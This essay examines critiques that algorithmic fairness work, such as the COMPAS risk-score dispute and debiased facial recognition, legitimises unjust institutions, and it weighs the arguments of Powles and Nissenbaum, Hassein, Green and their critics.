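# Does algorithmic fairness work make unjust institutions look acceptable? The critiques of Green, Powles and Nissenbaum, and Ochigame, and the replies

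## What algorithmic fairness is and what its critics say it does

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research and practice that defines fairness as a measurable property of an algorithm, usually how its outputs are distributed across groups such as races or sexes, and tries to make algorithms meet that definition. Computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers, journalists and civil rights groups work in it. The algorithms help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a visit from a welfare inspector or release from jail. Since about 2018, several scholars, some of them close to the field, have objected that a fair algorithm can protect an unjust institution. For example, if a court jails too many people before trial, a score that spreads the jailing evenly by race may make the court look better without reducing the number of people it jails.

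Much of the argument concerns American criminal courts, where the field found its best-known case.

### Risk scores and the COMPAS dispute

A risk assessment is a score that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date or be rearrested. Developers use the records of past defendants to find which characteristics went with that outcome, then combine them into a formula. Court staff enter a new defendant's details, and the judge sees a number or a label such as "high risk" but still makes the decision. Courts use these scores mostly in sentencing, parole and pretrial detention, which means jailing an accused person before trial. According to *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (Green, 2020), a quarter of people in the United States lived in a jurisdiction with a pretrial risk assessment in 2017, up from a tenth four years earlier.

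One of the most widely used products is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), from Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. Its questionnaire has 137 items, none about race. The company's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of these items record a defendant's needs and are not used to predict risk, though press accounts often describe the risk score as based on all 137.

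A Wisconsin case in *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation published in May 2016, shows how risk scores can affect a sentence. Paul Zilly had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools, and the two sides had agreed to a plea deal of a year in county jail. After looking at Zilly's scores, the judge called the assessment "about as bad as it could be", threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, the designer of COMPAS, which produced the scores, testified that he had not built it for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would likely have imposed without the score.

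The investigation's main finding was a statistical difference between black and white defendants. ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years, which they counted as reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the company labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The reporters counted medium and high together as "higher risk". Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black people had higher-risk scores, compared with 23% of white people. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white people had low scores, compared with 28% of black people.

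Northpointe, later renamed equivant, ran a different test on the same data, measuring how often a label turned out to be right. The results were similar for both races. Of the defendants with a higher-risk label, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. On that basis, the company's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. In a passage that ProPublica quoted, the company explained the unequal errors as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. It also accused the reporters of neglecting the base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs.

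ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* denied this. The reporters had run a regression that held later reoffending, criminal history, age and sex constant, and found that black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. This answer is weaker than it sounds, because holding reoffending constant means comparing people who had the same outcome. Error rates already make that comparison, so the regression could hardly settle which comparison should count.

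The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom ProPublica interviewed, probably put the disagreement best when he said that the score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but could be biased from a defendant's. A judge wants to know what a label predicts, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting the bad label anyway.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

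Both sides had calculated correctly, and researchers soon showed why. The company's defenders relied on calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in every group. Northpointe's own test used a closely related measure, predictive parity, which applies only to people above the cut-off. When a score has just two levels, calibration guarantees predictive parity. ProPublica relied on error-rate balance, which means that false positive and false negative rates are equal across groups. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who get a "high" label, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who get a "low" one.

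Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A the base rate is 50%, so 500 will reoffend, and in group B it is 20%, so 200 will. The score has two labels and is perfectly calibrated: in both groups, 60% of people labelled "high" reoffend and 10% of people labelled "low" do. These rates determine how many people in each group get each label. To total 500 reoffenders, group A must have 800 "highs", of whom 480 reoffend, and 200 "lows", of whom 20 do. To total 200, group B must have 200 "highs", of whom 120 reoffend, and 800 "lows", of whom 80 do.

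| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| "High" labels (of whom reoffend) | 800 (480) | 200 (120) |
| "Low" labels (of whom reoffend) | 200 (20) | 800 (80) |
| False positive rate | 320 of 500 = 64% | 80 of 800 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 20 of 500 = 4% | 80 of 200 = 40% |

A person who would never reoffend has a 64% chance of a "high" label in group A and a 10% chance in group B. This gap arises without any tampering, even though the label is equally trustworthy in both groups.

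The designers could instead equalize the error rates by adjusting the score until both groups have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%. Group A then has 450 people rated "high", of whom 350 (78%) reoffend. Group B has 300, of whom 140 (47%) reoffend. A "high" rating now implies a different chance of reoffending in each group, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the groups differently.

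Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relation in one line. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the share of "highs" who reoffend, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. Then

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.96, or 64%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 10%, for group B. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so wherever COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, some imbalance in errors was unavoidable. The size of the imbalance depends on how accurate the score is and where the cut-off falls.

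Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a more general theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They allowed any number of score levels and considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. All three can hold exactly only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and all three can hold approximately only if one of those two conditions does. The proof makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so it applies to a panel of judges scoring defendants by hand as well as to software, and returning to human judgement does not avoid the trade-off.

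The theorem takes base rates as given, which is a large assumption here because the Broward data record arrests, not crimes. If police arrest black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, part of the gap between the 51% and 39% base rates comes from policing, and a score can still be perfectly calibrated to those rates. Green reads the conflict as one between two ideas of equality.

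### Depoliticisation and legitimation

The dispute over COMPAS gave researchers a well-defined problem, and many papers followed on which definition of fairness to prefer. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on the subject before growing disillusioned with it, shows what that problem left out. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he asks whether the use of COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had looked for a racial disparity and found none. Even with equal error rates, one could still object to jailing people of any race for what they might do, and to using a score that a defendant can't understand or contest.

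Critics of the field call this kind of omission depoliticisation, which means treating a contested question of values or power as a technical matter for experts. The choice between calibration and error-rate balance is partly a choice about who should bear the harm from mistakes, and a statistician who makes it within a formula, without saying so, has depoliticised it. Whether to detain people on the basis of a prediction at all is a bigger question of the same kind. The mathematics does not make depoliticisation inevitable, because a legislature could read the same theorem and debate in public whose errors matter more.

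Legitimation is a process that makes people accept an institution as rightful, whether or not it deserves acceptance. The last clause matters because "legitimacy" has two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe in its authority. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if its power meets some standard of justification, whatever people believe. The political theorist David Beetham takes a position in between, holding that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which requires more than their approval. A survey can measure legitimacy in the descriptive sense, but it can't show that a court deserves the trust it gets.

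The critics' complaint depends on both senses, because it is that fairness work raises an institution's standing in people's eyes when its moral standing is poor. Without the moral premise, the complaint fails. If it is right to jail some defendants based on a careful prediction, then there is nothing wrong with a fairer score that leads the public to accept the practice. People can therefore agree on every fact about public opinion and still disagree about whether there is a problem. Green at least is open about the standard he applies, which comes from the movement to abolish prisons. Many people who want fewer prisoners would not go that far.

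People may come to trust an algorithm more without becoming more accepting of the institution that uses it. A defendant, for example, might trust a risk score more but trust pretrial detention no more than before. The critics are mainly worried about trust in the institution, and evidence about trust in the algorithm bears on that only indirectly.

### The critics and their four claims

Three statements of the argument are the best known. Julia Powles, a legal scholar, and Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2018 that the effort to solve bias diverts attention from whether to build a system at all. Ben Green, then at Harvard, argued in 2020 that risk scores are a poor tool for reducing imprisonment and are likely to make it look more legitimate. In *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist now at Leiden University, traced the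 pursuit of fairness by calculation back to long before computers and presented today's version as partly a means of containing regulation. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), Abebe, Barocas and colleagues granted much of the criticism but argued that technical work can still support deeper reform.

The critics tend to conflate several claims. These are better assessed separately, because each could be true while the others were false, and different evidence is relevant to each.

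The *narrowing claim* is that fairness work leads people to ask whether a score treats groups alike and to stop asking whether it predicts anything useful, whether defendants can challenge it, or whether anyone should use it. The evidence is what people discussed in research papers, hearings, and news coverage, and what they wrote into laws. Counting topics isn't enough by itself. If most papers on risk scores are about racial disparity, that might be because disparity crowded out other concerns, or because it drew in people who would otherwise have ignored risk scores. It would help to compare discussions before and after the fairness debate arrived, or in places it reached and places it did not.

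The *acceptance claim* is that fairness work makes systems, and the institutions behind them, more acceptable to the public or to the officials who run them. This is legitimation in the strict sense. It is also the easiest of the four claims to test, since an experimenter can tell randomly chosen people that a system has passed a fairness test, tell others nothing, and compare their approval. But not all fairness work should raise approval. ProPublica's investigation was fairness work, and it hurt the reputation of COMPAS. An assurance that a system is fair and a finding that it is unfair should move opinion in opposite directions, so the claim is plausible only for assurances, or for findings of problems that a vendor then announces it has fixed. Officials can also keep accepting a system after it is criticized. The Washington Post (2016) noted that the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the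 COMPAS controversy in the same ruling that upheld the use of the score in sentencing.

Displacement occurs when a small reform reduces the support, attention or money available for a larger one. The *displacement claim* is that fairness work does this to structural reform, which changes an institution's purposes, powers or scale and not only how it makes individual decisions. Abebe and colleagues take the worry seriously and give an example from education, where equalising offers of college admission across groups might become a "less ambitious substitute" for improving high schools in poor neighbourhoods. Establishing displacement requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a state that adopted a fairer risk score would instead have closed jails or kept its old bail system. Histories of particular reforms can help, especially where similar places chose differently,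 and so can records of how campaigners spent their money and how legislators voted. A small reform might also help bring about a larger one. Narayanan, who has largely lost patience with the fairness frame, concedes that the claim that small improvements forestall deeper ones "is hard to test empirically".

The last claim, the *interest claim*, is that fairness work serves the interests that fund it. Ochigame, who spent 14 months as a student researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, made this claim most bluntly in an essay for The Intercept, *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), which describes talk of ethical AI as "aligned strategically" with an effort by technology firms to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Using the language or institutions of ethics to avoid binding rules is commonly called ethics washing. Evidence for or against the claim could come from funding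 records, lobbying positions, internal messages, and comparisons of what funded and unfunded researchers conclude. It is easier to show that a firm paid for research or benefited from it than to show that the money changed what researchers found or what legislators did, and a company may benefit from a bias test that is also sound.

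## Powles and Nissenbaum on bias as a diversion from whether to build

The best-known statement of the narrowing claim is Powles and Nissenbaum's short essay *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, from December 2018. Powles had tried out much of it that May in a talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. The talk listed five "seductive diversions" in discussions of AI, with bias last. The others were trolley problems, definitions of "algorithm" so abstract that they leave out the people affected, speculation about superintelligence, and panels that seat technology companies beside their would-be regulators. Powles also complained that a whole day of talks on AI had not mentioned the companies leading it. The criticism was about corporate power from the start, and fairness research was one example of a diversion from it.

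### The steps of the argument

The essay begins by arguing that software trained on the records of a discriminatory society learns the discrimination too, so treating bias as a fault in the computing hides its social causes. The sociologist Mike Zajko, in *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020), reaches a similar conclusion by separating two meanings of "bias", inaccuracy and undesirability. Better data can correct an inaccuracy, but an accurate system can still reproduce something undesirable, as when an image search for a male-dominated job returns photographs of men. Zajko's hardest case is Canada, where many indigenous people have poorer schools, health care and basic infrastructure after generations of colonisation. Removing prejudice from every official and every algorithm would leave most of that inequality in place.

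This is true, but it isn't enough to support the essay's argument, because a remedy can work without addressing the cause. A lender that stops marking down applicants from black neighbourhoods helps those applicants, even if it does nothing about why the neighbourhoods are segregated.

Powles and Nissenbaum also argue that successfully removing bias can do harm. In the talk, Powles's example was a recent finding that commercial facial recognition performed poorly on African American women. The usual remedy is to improve the software, which Powles called "rather perverse", since the improved software can be used to surveil people who already face discrimination. Zajko writes that a world without bias could be one where "every person is equally surveilled and controlled". The activist Malkia Cyril raised the same objection in MediaJustice's *Google reportedly targeted people with dark skin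 to improve facial recognition*, when Google was collecting data from people with dark skin to make its software more accurate. *Facing Identity* (2024) describes a wider pattern in which computer scientists called for more representative datasets, and activists and critical scholars answered that inclusion would mean more surveillance.

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale extends the point from faces to lending in the LPE Project's *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*. Financial technology firms promise to include people whom banks ignore, and a regulator could check the firms' credit scores for bias. In Kenya, however, some mobile loans cost as much as 100% a year, and one Nairobi resident said that the apps "give you money gently, and then they come for your neck". Equal access to such loans may not be worth having.

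Still, the argument works only for systems that hurt the people they recognise. Powles's talk also praised software that finds tiny lesions in medical images. If that software missed lesions on dark skin, correcting it would clearly be good. Whether to welcome a fairer version of a system therefore depends on whether the system harms its subjects, and the example of police cameras can't show whether a diagnostic tool or a hiring test does.

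Powles and Nissenbaum's central complaint in the essay is that debate about bias crowds out larger questions. In a passage that Pasquale quotes, they ask, "Which systems really deserve to be built?" They also ask which problems most need attention, who is best placed to build the systems, and who decides. They want accountability from outside the companies, and a way for citizens to contest any system that affects them and obtain redress. In the talk, Powles was more specific about what gets neglected. Powles observed that nearly everyone who writes about these problems ends up suggesting something like the Food and Drug Administration, to examine systems before companies deploy them at scale, but that hardly anyone works out what such a regulator would look like. One reason Powles gave was that researchers find it hard to get funding for uncomfortable questions. Another complaint was that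 every computer science group in AI that Powles knew had members with half-time jobs at technology companies. These remarks are relevant to the interest claim, but only as one insider's impression.

The essay also explains why companies might welcome the debate. In the talk, Powles had said only that excited stories about AI normalise rather crude statistical tools and "help make them inevitable". The essay adds that admitting bias helps too. Calling a product flawless invites people to prove otherwise. If the company instead admits to bias and promises to work on it, the objection becomes a request for repairs, and everyone discusses those on the assumption that the product is staying. Nobody can fully remove a bias with social roots, which also helps the company, because the work never ends and each partial improvement can be presented as a success. Mühlhoff (2025), in *Power Aware Ethics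 of AI Manifesto*, similarly complains that exposing bias and putting "fairness" into practice have become "bug-fixing services to the industry".

This part of the essay is a version of the acceptance claim, and not all companies have behaved as it predicts. Northpointe conceded nothing when ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias. Microsoft and IBM fit the claim better. Abebe and colleagues note that both responded to findings of unequal accuracy by reporting that they had improved their facial analysis software. Neither episode shows whether the public became more willing to accept the products.

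### Hassein's case against being recognised

Nabil Hassein, a software developer and organizer in Brooklyn, made the argument about faces before the talk, in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (August 2017). Hassein had heard Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, describe wearing a white mask so that software would detect her face. Hassein sympathised and supported the group's goals "abstractly", but asked who would gain from software that could reliably identify black people.

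As a police and prison abolitionist, Hassein thought the answer was the police. Half of American adults were already in a face recognition database that law enforcement could use, and Baltimore police had used the technology to identify participants in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. Hassein expected that no technology under police control would benefit black people, so going unrecognised might bring "some temporary advantages". Hassein also recalled that colour film once rendered dark skin badly, and that this was corrected mainly because furniture makers and chocolate sellers wanted better pictures of their products. Samudzi (2019) later asked in The Daily Beast why black people would fight to be "more legible to a system designed to police us", in an article titled *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*.

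Recognition software can fail in two ways, however, and only one protects people. It may miss a face in a crowd, in which case the police leave that person alone, but it may also match the face to someone else's, and the police may then go to the wrong home. Leaving the software inaccurate while the police are using it therefore harms people too.

Hassein answers that people should demand a ban on police use of "such unreliable surveillance technologies". But that demand relies on the technology being unreliable. If the reason for a ban is that the software fails on black faces, the vendor can remove that reason by retraining the software, though an objection to the surveillance itself would still apply. Campaigners against face recognition will be tempted to cite its errors, because errors are easier to prove than oppression, but they lose the argument once the errors are gone. This risk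 is probably a better reason than any diversion of attention to worry that work on bias displaces the question of whether to build.

### Nissenbaum's earlier work on bias

Nissenbaum had helped to establish bias as a subject for computer scientists. *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which she wrote with Batya Friedman, is still an important reference point, and Ulnicane and Aden set out its definitions in *Power and politics in framing bias in Artificial Intelligence policy* (2023). A system is biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favour of others. The discrimination is unfair if the system denies someone a good, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

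Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguished three sources of bias. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes. Technical bias comes from the constraints of the technology, and emergent bias comes from the setting in which people use a system. They proposed judging a system's quality by its freedom from bias as well as its reliability, accuracy and efficiency.

The two positions are mostly compatible. The 1996 paper already traced some bias to society, so the opening step of the 2018 essay was not a change of mind. A list of quality criteria also doesn't imply that every high-quality system should exist. But the positions conflict over what a designer should do next. In the 1996 paper, removing bias makes a system better, so the designer has a reason to do it. The 2018 essay holds that removing bias from an oppressive system can make matters worse, so the designer may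 have a reason to stop. To hold both views, one must treat freedom from bias as a virtue only in systems that ought to exist, a condition that the 1996 criteria do not contain.

Zajko thinks the older framework is part of the problem. Researchers who try to correct for "societal bias", a category Zajko traces to Friedman and Nissenbaum, typically treat the source of the inequality as outside their analysis. That criticism applies more to many users of the framework than to the framework itself, which at least gives social institutions their own category.

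### Does bias crowd out the larger question?

Powles and Nissenbaum assert that work on bias diverts attention from the question of whether to build a system, but they don't measure this diversion. The claim holds only if attention is scarce, so that time spent on error rates is taken from that question. That is plausible for one researcher's week or the agenda of one hearing. It is much less plausible for a whole society over several years, since scandals about bias can also draw new people into the debate.

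Pasquale's experience offers some support for Powles and Nissenbaum. In *Odd Numbers*, an essay for Real Life, Pasquale admits having been "part of the problem" by concentrating on narrow legal questions and playing down political economy, and cites a 2016 talk about how to reform Uber's rating and "deactivating" of drivers. This is one person's recollection, and Pasquale did eventually get to the larger questions.

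Pasquale's LPE Project post describes a "first wave" of research that improves existing systems and a "second wave" that asks whether anyone should use them, and it calls the two "largely complementary" at present. The first wave has made the public aware of AI's faults, and the second has slowed deployment, which gives reformers time to fix problems. Pasquale expects the two to clash at times, for example over adding minority faces to databases. Boing Boing's *Second wave Algorithmic Accountability* (2019) praises the Powles and Nissenbaum essay as a good summary of the second wave, so not all of the essay's admirers took it to mean that first-wave work should stop.

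Hassein's essay is slight evidence against the claim that work on bias crowds out the question of whether to build, because a talk about biased software prompted it. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020), a technical study, is another such piece of evidence. In it, the researchers warn that better performance can make face recognition more useful for oppression, and they decline to advocate technical improvements without a larger discussion of the technology's legality and proper use. Their warning puts the supposedly missing question in front of engineers, even if a cynic could call an ethics paragraph in a paper about performance a diversion.

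Ulnicane and Aden collected 49 policy documents on AI by governments, international organisations, think tanks and consultancies in Europe and the United States, then closely read those that discussed bias in any depth. A few of the 49 did not mention bias, and several mentioned it only in passing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that bias had come to dominate the discussion. The documents that did discuss it attributed it to unrepresentative data, but also to long-standing inequality, a homogeneous workforce and weak regulation. The most detailed treatments came from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, which in its 2018 report also criticised the concentration of the AI sector and the imbalance of power between companies and the people they serve.

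So the documents that discussed bias most also discussed power at length. That counts against a strong form of the narrowing claim, though not decisively. The AI Now writers were already critics and might have written even more about power if bias had been less prominent. Ulnicane and Aden also find a powerful technical framing in the documents, which presents AI as the cure for human prejudice. And a policy report can list weak regulation among the causes of bias without leading anyone to draft a law.

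The critique has since appeared in practical guidance. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) tells AI product teams to think about power instead of bias and to recognise that all AI is political. Such advice assumes that people who started with bias can go on to ask larger questions.

### Benthall's reply and where the argument stops

In December 2018 the researcher Sebastian Benthall replied to Powles and Nissenbaum that the politics of AI ethics is itself a diversion from capitalism. The reply is awkward for them because it has the same form as their own argument. If debiasing a face recogniser distracts from the question of whether to build it, then debating that question may distract from the economic system that makes it profitable. Hassein's 2017 essay had already come close to this position, ending with the claim that liberation is possible "only in a socialist world".

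An essay in Triple Ampersand (2026) tests the idea by asking whether an ethical question about AI would disappear or lose its significance under a socialised system. Some questions might, such as who profits from a predatory loan, but questions about surveillance probably would not. A state that owned every technology company could still use face recognition against dissidents, and in *Odd Numbers* Pasquale's example of technology that could smother a protest movement is the apparatus that Beijing deploys in Xinjiang. The question of whether to build a system is therefore not just a question about capitalism.

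That answers Benthall on one point, but it doesn't say where arguments of this form should stop, since someone can name a larger problem behind almost any problem. The critic also has to show that work on the smaller problem takes something away from work on the larger one, and that work on the larger one would otherwise make progress. The second condition is especially hard to meet in Benthall's version, because a city council can't end capitalism by a vote, whereas San Francisco banned its city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. But if the chance of getting something done decides where to stop, that also favours the fairness researchers, because a company can usually retrain a model sooner than a council can pass a ban.

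## Green on fair risk scores and the legitimacy of imprisonment

Powles and Nissenbaum asked which systems deserve to exist but gave no test for deciding. Ben Green asked much the same question about the risk scores used in American courts, and he judges a reform by whether it makes the country rely less on prison. He takes this test from prison abolitionists, who hope eventually to replace prisons with other ways of preventing and responding to harm. They don't propose to empty every prison at once, but they object to reforms that make punishment more humane without creating alternatives to it.

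Many of the people who promoted risk scores also wanted fewer people in jail. In 2017 Senators Kamala Harris and Rand Paul proposed replacing money bail with risk scores, so that release would depend on risk rather than wealth. Arnold Ventures, the organisation behind a score that courts in nineteen states use, said it wanted far less pretrial detention. On Green's account, these reformers assumed that scores make decisions objective and that objective decisions will reduce the number of people in jail. He rejects both assumptions. His case against the second depends partly on abolitionism, but his case against the first doesn't, because anyone can check how much human judgement a score leaves in place.

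### Where discretion survives

Risk in pretrial tools usually means the chance of rearrest or a missed court date, which leaves out the effects of jail on defendants. Under that definition, release always looks riskier than detention. Green cites research showing that detention makes defendants more likely to plead guilty and receive long sentences, and that it increases later crime enough to cancel out the crime it prevents in the short run.

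Court staff then produce some of the data through interviews. COMPAS includes the question "Is there much crime in your neighborhood?", and another tool has a category for "Anger Management Problems". In 2016 a New York prisoner was denied parole because a coordinator had answered "yes" to a question about notable disciplinary issues, although the prisoner had gone a decade without an infraction. Staff also know how their answers affect the score. In one study of probation, officers played down risk factors for members of minorities who had committed minor offences, and played them up for people who had committed sexual or violent ones. This discretion undermines the claim to objectivity. But some of those officers used it to protect people whom a stricter reading would have marked as risky, which fits badly with Green's later statement that such discretion "typically resists decarceral goals".

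Someone must also decide which probabilities count as "high". No prominent tool simply shows the judge a probability. COMPAS divides a population into tenths, so a score of 10 means that a defendant ranks as riskier than most of that population, not that rearrest is 90% or 100% likely. In American tools, the top category can correspond to a rearrest rate as low as 3.8%. Officials can also change the cutoff later, as Immigration and Customs Enforcement did in 2017 when it altered its tool to recommend "detain" in every case.

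Finally, judges choose how to respond to risk scores, and in Kentucky, Virginia and elsewhere they often overruled scores that favoured release. In two experiments that Green ran with Yiling Chen, scores that pointed to higher risk swayed participants more when the defendant was black. The participants were online workers, not judges. Green accepted this limitation when a listener raised it at a talk, according to live notes on Joho the Blog. A study of Broward County found something similar among judges, who penalised black defendants more than white ones for scoring just above a cut-off.

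None of this is a decisive objection to risk scores. Green concedes that every reform leaves some room for judgement, but a score changes how visible that judgement is. Probation officers have told researchers that scores give them defensible grounds for their decisions and make them less vulnerable to criticism. This is probably the best evidence in Green's paper for the acceptance claim, because the officers are describing depoliticisation from their own experience. However, it concerns risk scores in general, not scores that have passed a fairness test.

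### Three charges from the critique of rights

Green explains why risk scores disappoint reformers by drawing on the "critique of rights", which American legal scholars such as Duncan Kennedy and Mark Tushnet developed in the late twentieth century. They held that winning a right in court does less for the weak than liberals expect and can even work against them. For example, schools stayed segregated long after the Supreme Court ruled segregation unconstitutional. Green thinks a fair risk score is much like a right to a fair procedure, and he criticises it as indeterminate, individualistic and legitimising.

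A score is indeterminate if adopting it doesn't settle what will happen. Green's historical example is the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which set up guidelines to leave judges less room for prejudice. The guidelines shifted power from judges to prosecutors, and both imprisonment and racial disparities grew. Whoever controls a score's threshold has a similar power. But indeterminacy alone is no reason to expect harm, because adopting an indeterminate score doesn't settle whether the results will be bad. Green also needs the premise that the pressure on criminal courts is mostly towards punishment. That has been true of the United States for much of the past fifty years, but it varies by place and by election.

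The charge of individualism has two parts. A score attaches risk to a person, so the obvious response is to do something to that person, although better housing, health care and jobs would lower risk across a whole neighbourhood. Supporters of scores also locate bias in the minds of judges, although much racial disadvantage comes from laws and institutions. The researchers Logan Koepke and David Robinson call one result "zombie predictions". If a court starts sending defendants text-message reminders and more of them appear, a score built on older records will keep overestimating how many will miss court. A developer can fix that by retraining the score, so here Green has found poor maintenance more than a flaw in the idea of risk scoring. He also raises a broader problem, a version of the narrowing claim, which is harder to fix. Officials can rank defendants for decades without asking why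 so many people from one neighbourhood rank high.

Green's most serious charge is that risk scores make imprisonment seem legitimate. Reformers who rely on them take for granted that courts should jail people for what they might do, and try only to choose those people better. His example is preventive detention, the jailing of defendants before trial because they seem dangerous. The Supreme Court did not approve the practice until *United States v. Salerno* in 1987, when Justices Marshall and Brennan dissented, calling it "incompatible with the fundamental human rights protected by our Constitution". Thirty years later, officials were describing detention by risk score as "modern" and "smart" reform. In Green's view, a reformer who accepts the score has also accepted the ruling in *Salerno*. He adds that even a score that fails to reduce jailing may make the system seem fairer and weaken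 the political will for larger changes.

That sentence contains both the acceptance claim and the displacement claim, and Green gives little direct evidence for either. Officials' publicity shows only how they wanted people to see the scores. The dates are also a problem for his argument. The Court had approved preventive detention decades before most Americans lived in places that used pretrial scores, so the practice didn't need scores to become lawful. Scores may instead have won over reformers who would otherwise have opposed preventive detention, and several criminal defence organisations did endorse them in 2017. But Green's *Data Science as Political Action* (2018) also records that in July 2018 more than a hundred advocacy groups called for releasing most accused people without using risk scores at all. The charges are also in tension with each other. If a score's effect on jail numbers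 depends on local politics, its effect on public opinion probably does too, and the same tool might legitimise detention in one county and discredit it in another.

### The older dispute over rights

Legal scholars were debating whether fair procedures help sustain unfair societies long before courts used software to score risk. In *Legitimizing Racial Discrimination through Antidiscrimination Law* (1978), Alan Freeman argued that American courts saw discrimination from the perpetrator's perspective, as misconduct by particular people. Once the law had stopped those people, judges considered the problem solved, and the bad schools and low wages that remained seemed to be nobody's fault.

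Tushnet was more sweeping. In *Poor People Lose* (2013), Paul Butler, a law professor at Georgetown, quotes his view that "nothing whatever follows from a court's adoption of some legal rule", and that a victory in court can impede further progress. Butler applies this to *Gideon v. Wainwright*, the 1963 ruling that gave poor people facing serious charges a right to a lawyer at public expense. The United States imprisoned about 126 people per 100,000 in 1960 and 504 in 2008. The incarceration rate for black people rose from about twice the rate for white people to seven times. (Butler's figures for black imprisonment alone, 660 per 100,000 in 1960 and 3,074 in 2010, exaggerate the rise, because the first covers both sexes and the second only men.) He concludes that a poor black defendant had a better chance of avoiding prison in 1962 than fifty years later, and that *Gideon* gave the courts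 an impartial and respectable appearance they didn't deserve.

Butler attributes the growth in imprisonment mainly to the war on drugs and tough-on-crime politics and doesn't claim that *Gideon* caused it, so his figures show only that lawyers failed to stop it. They can't show that *Gideon* reduced opposition to the courts, because nobody knows how much opposition there would have been without the ruling. Green relies on Butler for the idea that a fair process can make unjust results look legitimate, so his argument has the same gap.

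Lawyers also do some good in the meantime. An essay in Inquest that shares Butler's doubts about *Gideon* reports that, on the most favourable evidence, abler defenders cut average sentences by 24%. The essay adds that American punishment would still be the harshest in the world after such a cut. Even so, a person who would otherwise serve four years would spend nearly a year less in prison.

In *Race, Reform, and Retrenchment*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1988) accepted much of the critique of rights but still defended them. She agreed that antidiscrimination law had removed the symbols of racial oppression while leaving most black Americans materially subordinate. But she thought the gains were real. Official segregation had marked every black person as inferior, so ending it mattered to all of them, and it opened schools and careers to some. Crenshaw also thought the critics misunderstood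 how movements win. She argued that people with little power have to state their demands in terms an institution already claims to honour, because it can easily ignore any others. Civil rights campaigners used the language of equal citizenship to expose the gap between what the country professed and what it did, and the critics had no comparable language to replace it. She recommended the "pragmatic use of legal rights", together with work to expose supposedly neutral rules as racist.

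Green cites Crenshaw's article, but only on the difference between formal and substantive equality, and he doesn't answer her reply. That reply suggests a defence of fairness metrics. Courts say that they treat the races alike, and ProPublica used error rates to hold one court to that claim. The parallel is imperfect, because a defendant can plead a right in court but not a false positive rate. Crenshaw's argument therefore supports fairness tests mainly when reporters, campaigners or defence lawyers run them, and much less when vendors run them for their own marketing.

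### Human bias, population inequity and the perfect predictor

Green distinguishes two things people mean when they call a score biased. *Human bias* enters when the records behind the score reflect prejudice, for example when heavy policing of black neighbourhoods inflates the recorded reoffending of black defendants. *Population inequity* enters when the records are accurate and the groups really differ, because discrimination has made their lives different. The distinction is close to Freeman's, although Green doesn't cite him.

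Green holds that black Americans are at higher risk of committing crimes, even after allowing for distortion in the arrest data, and that segregation, underfunded schools and the war on drugs are among the causes. This position is more open to criticism than blaming the whole gap in arrests on the police. Some of his evidence comes from federal homicide statistics, which selective policing distorts less than it distorts drug arrest figures, but which provide little evidence about minor offences. No one knows how much of the gap in Broward County's base rates comes from differences in offending and how much from policing.

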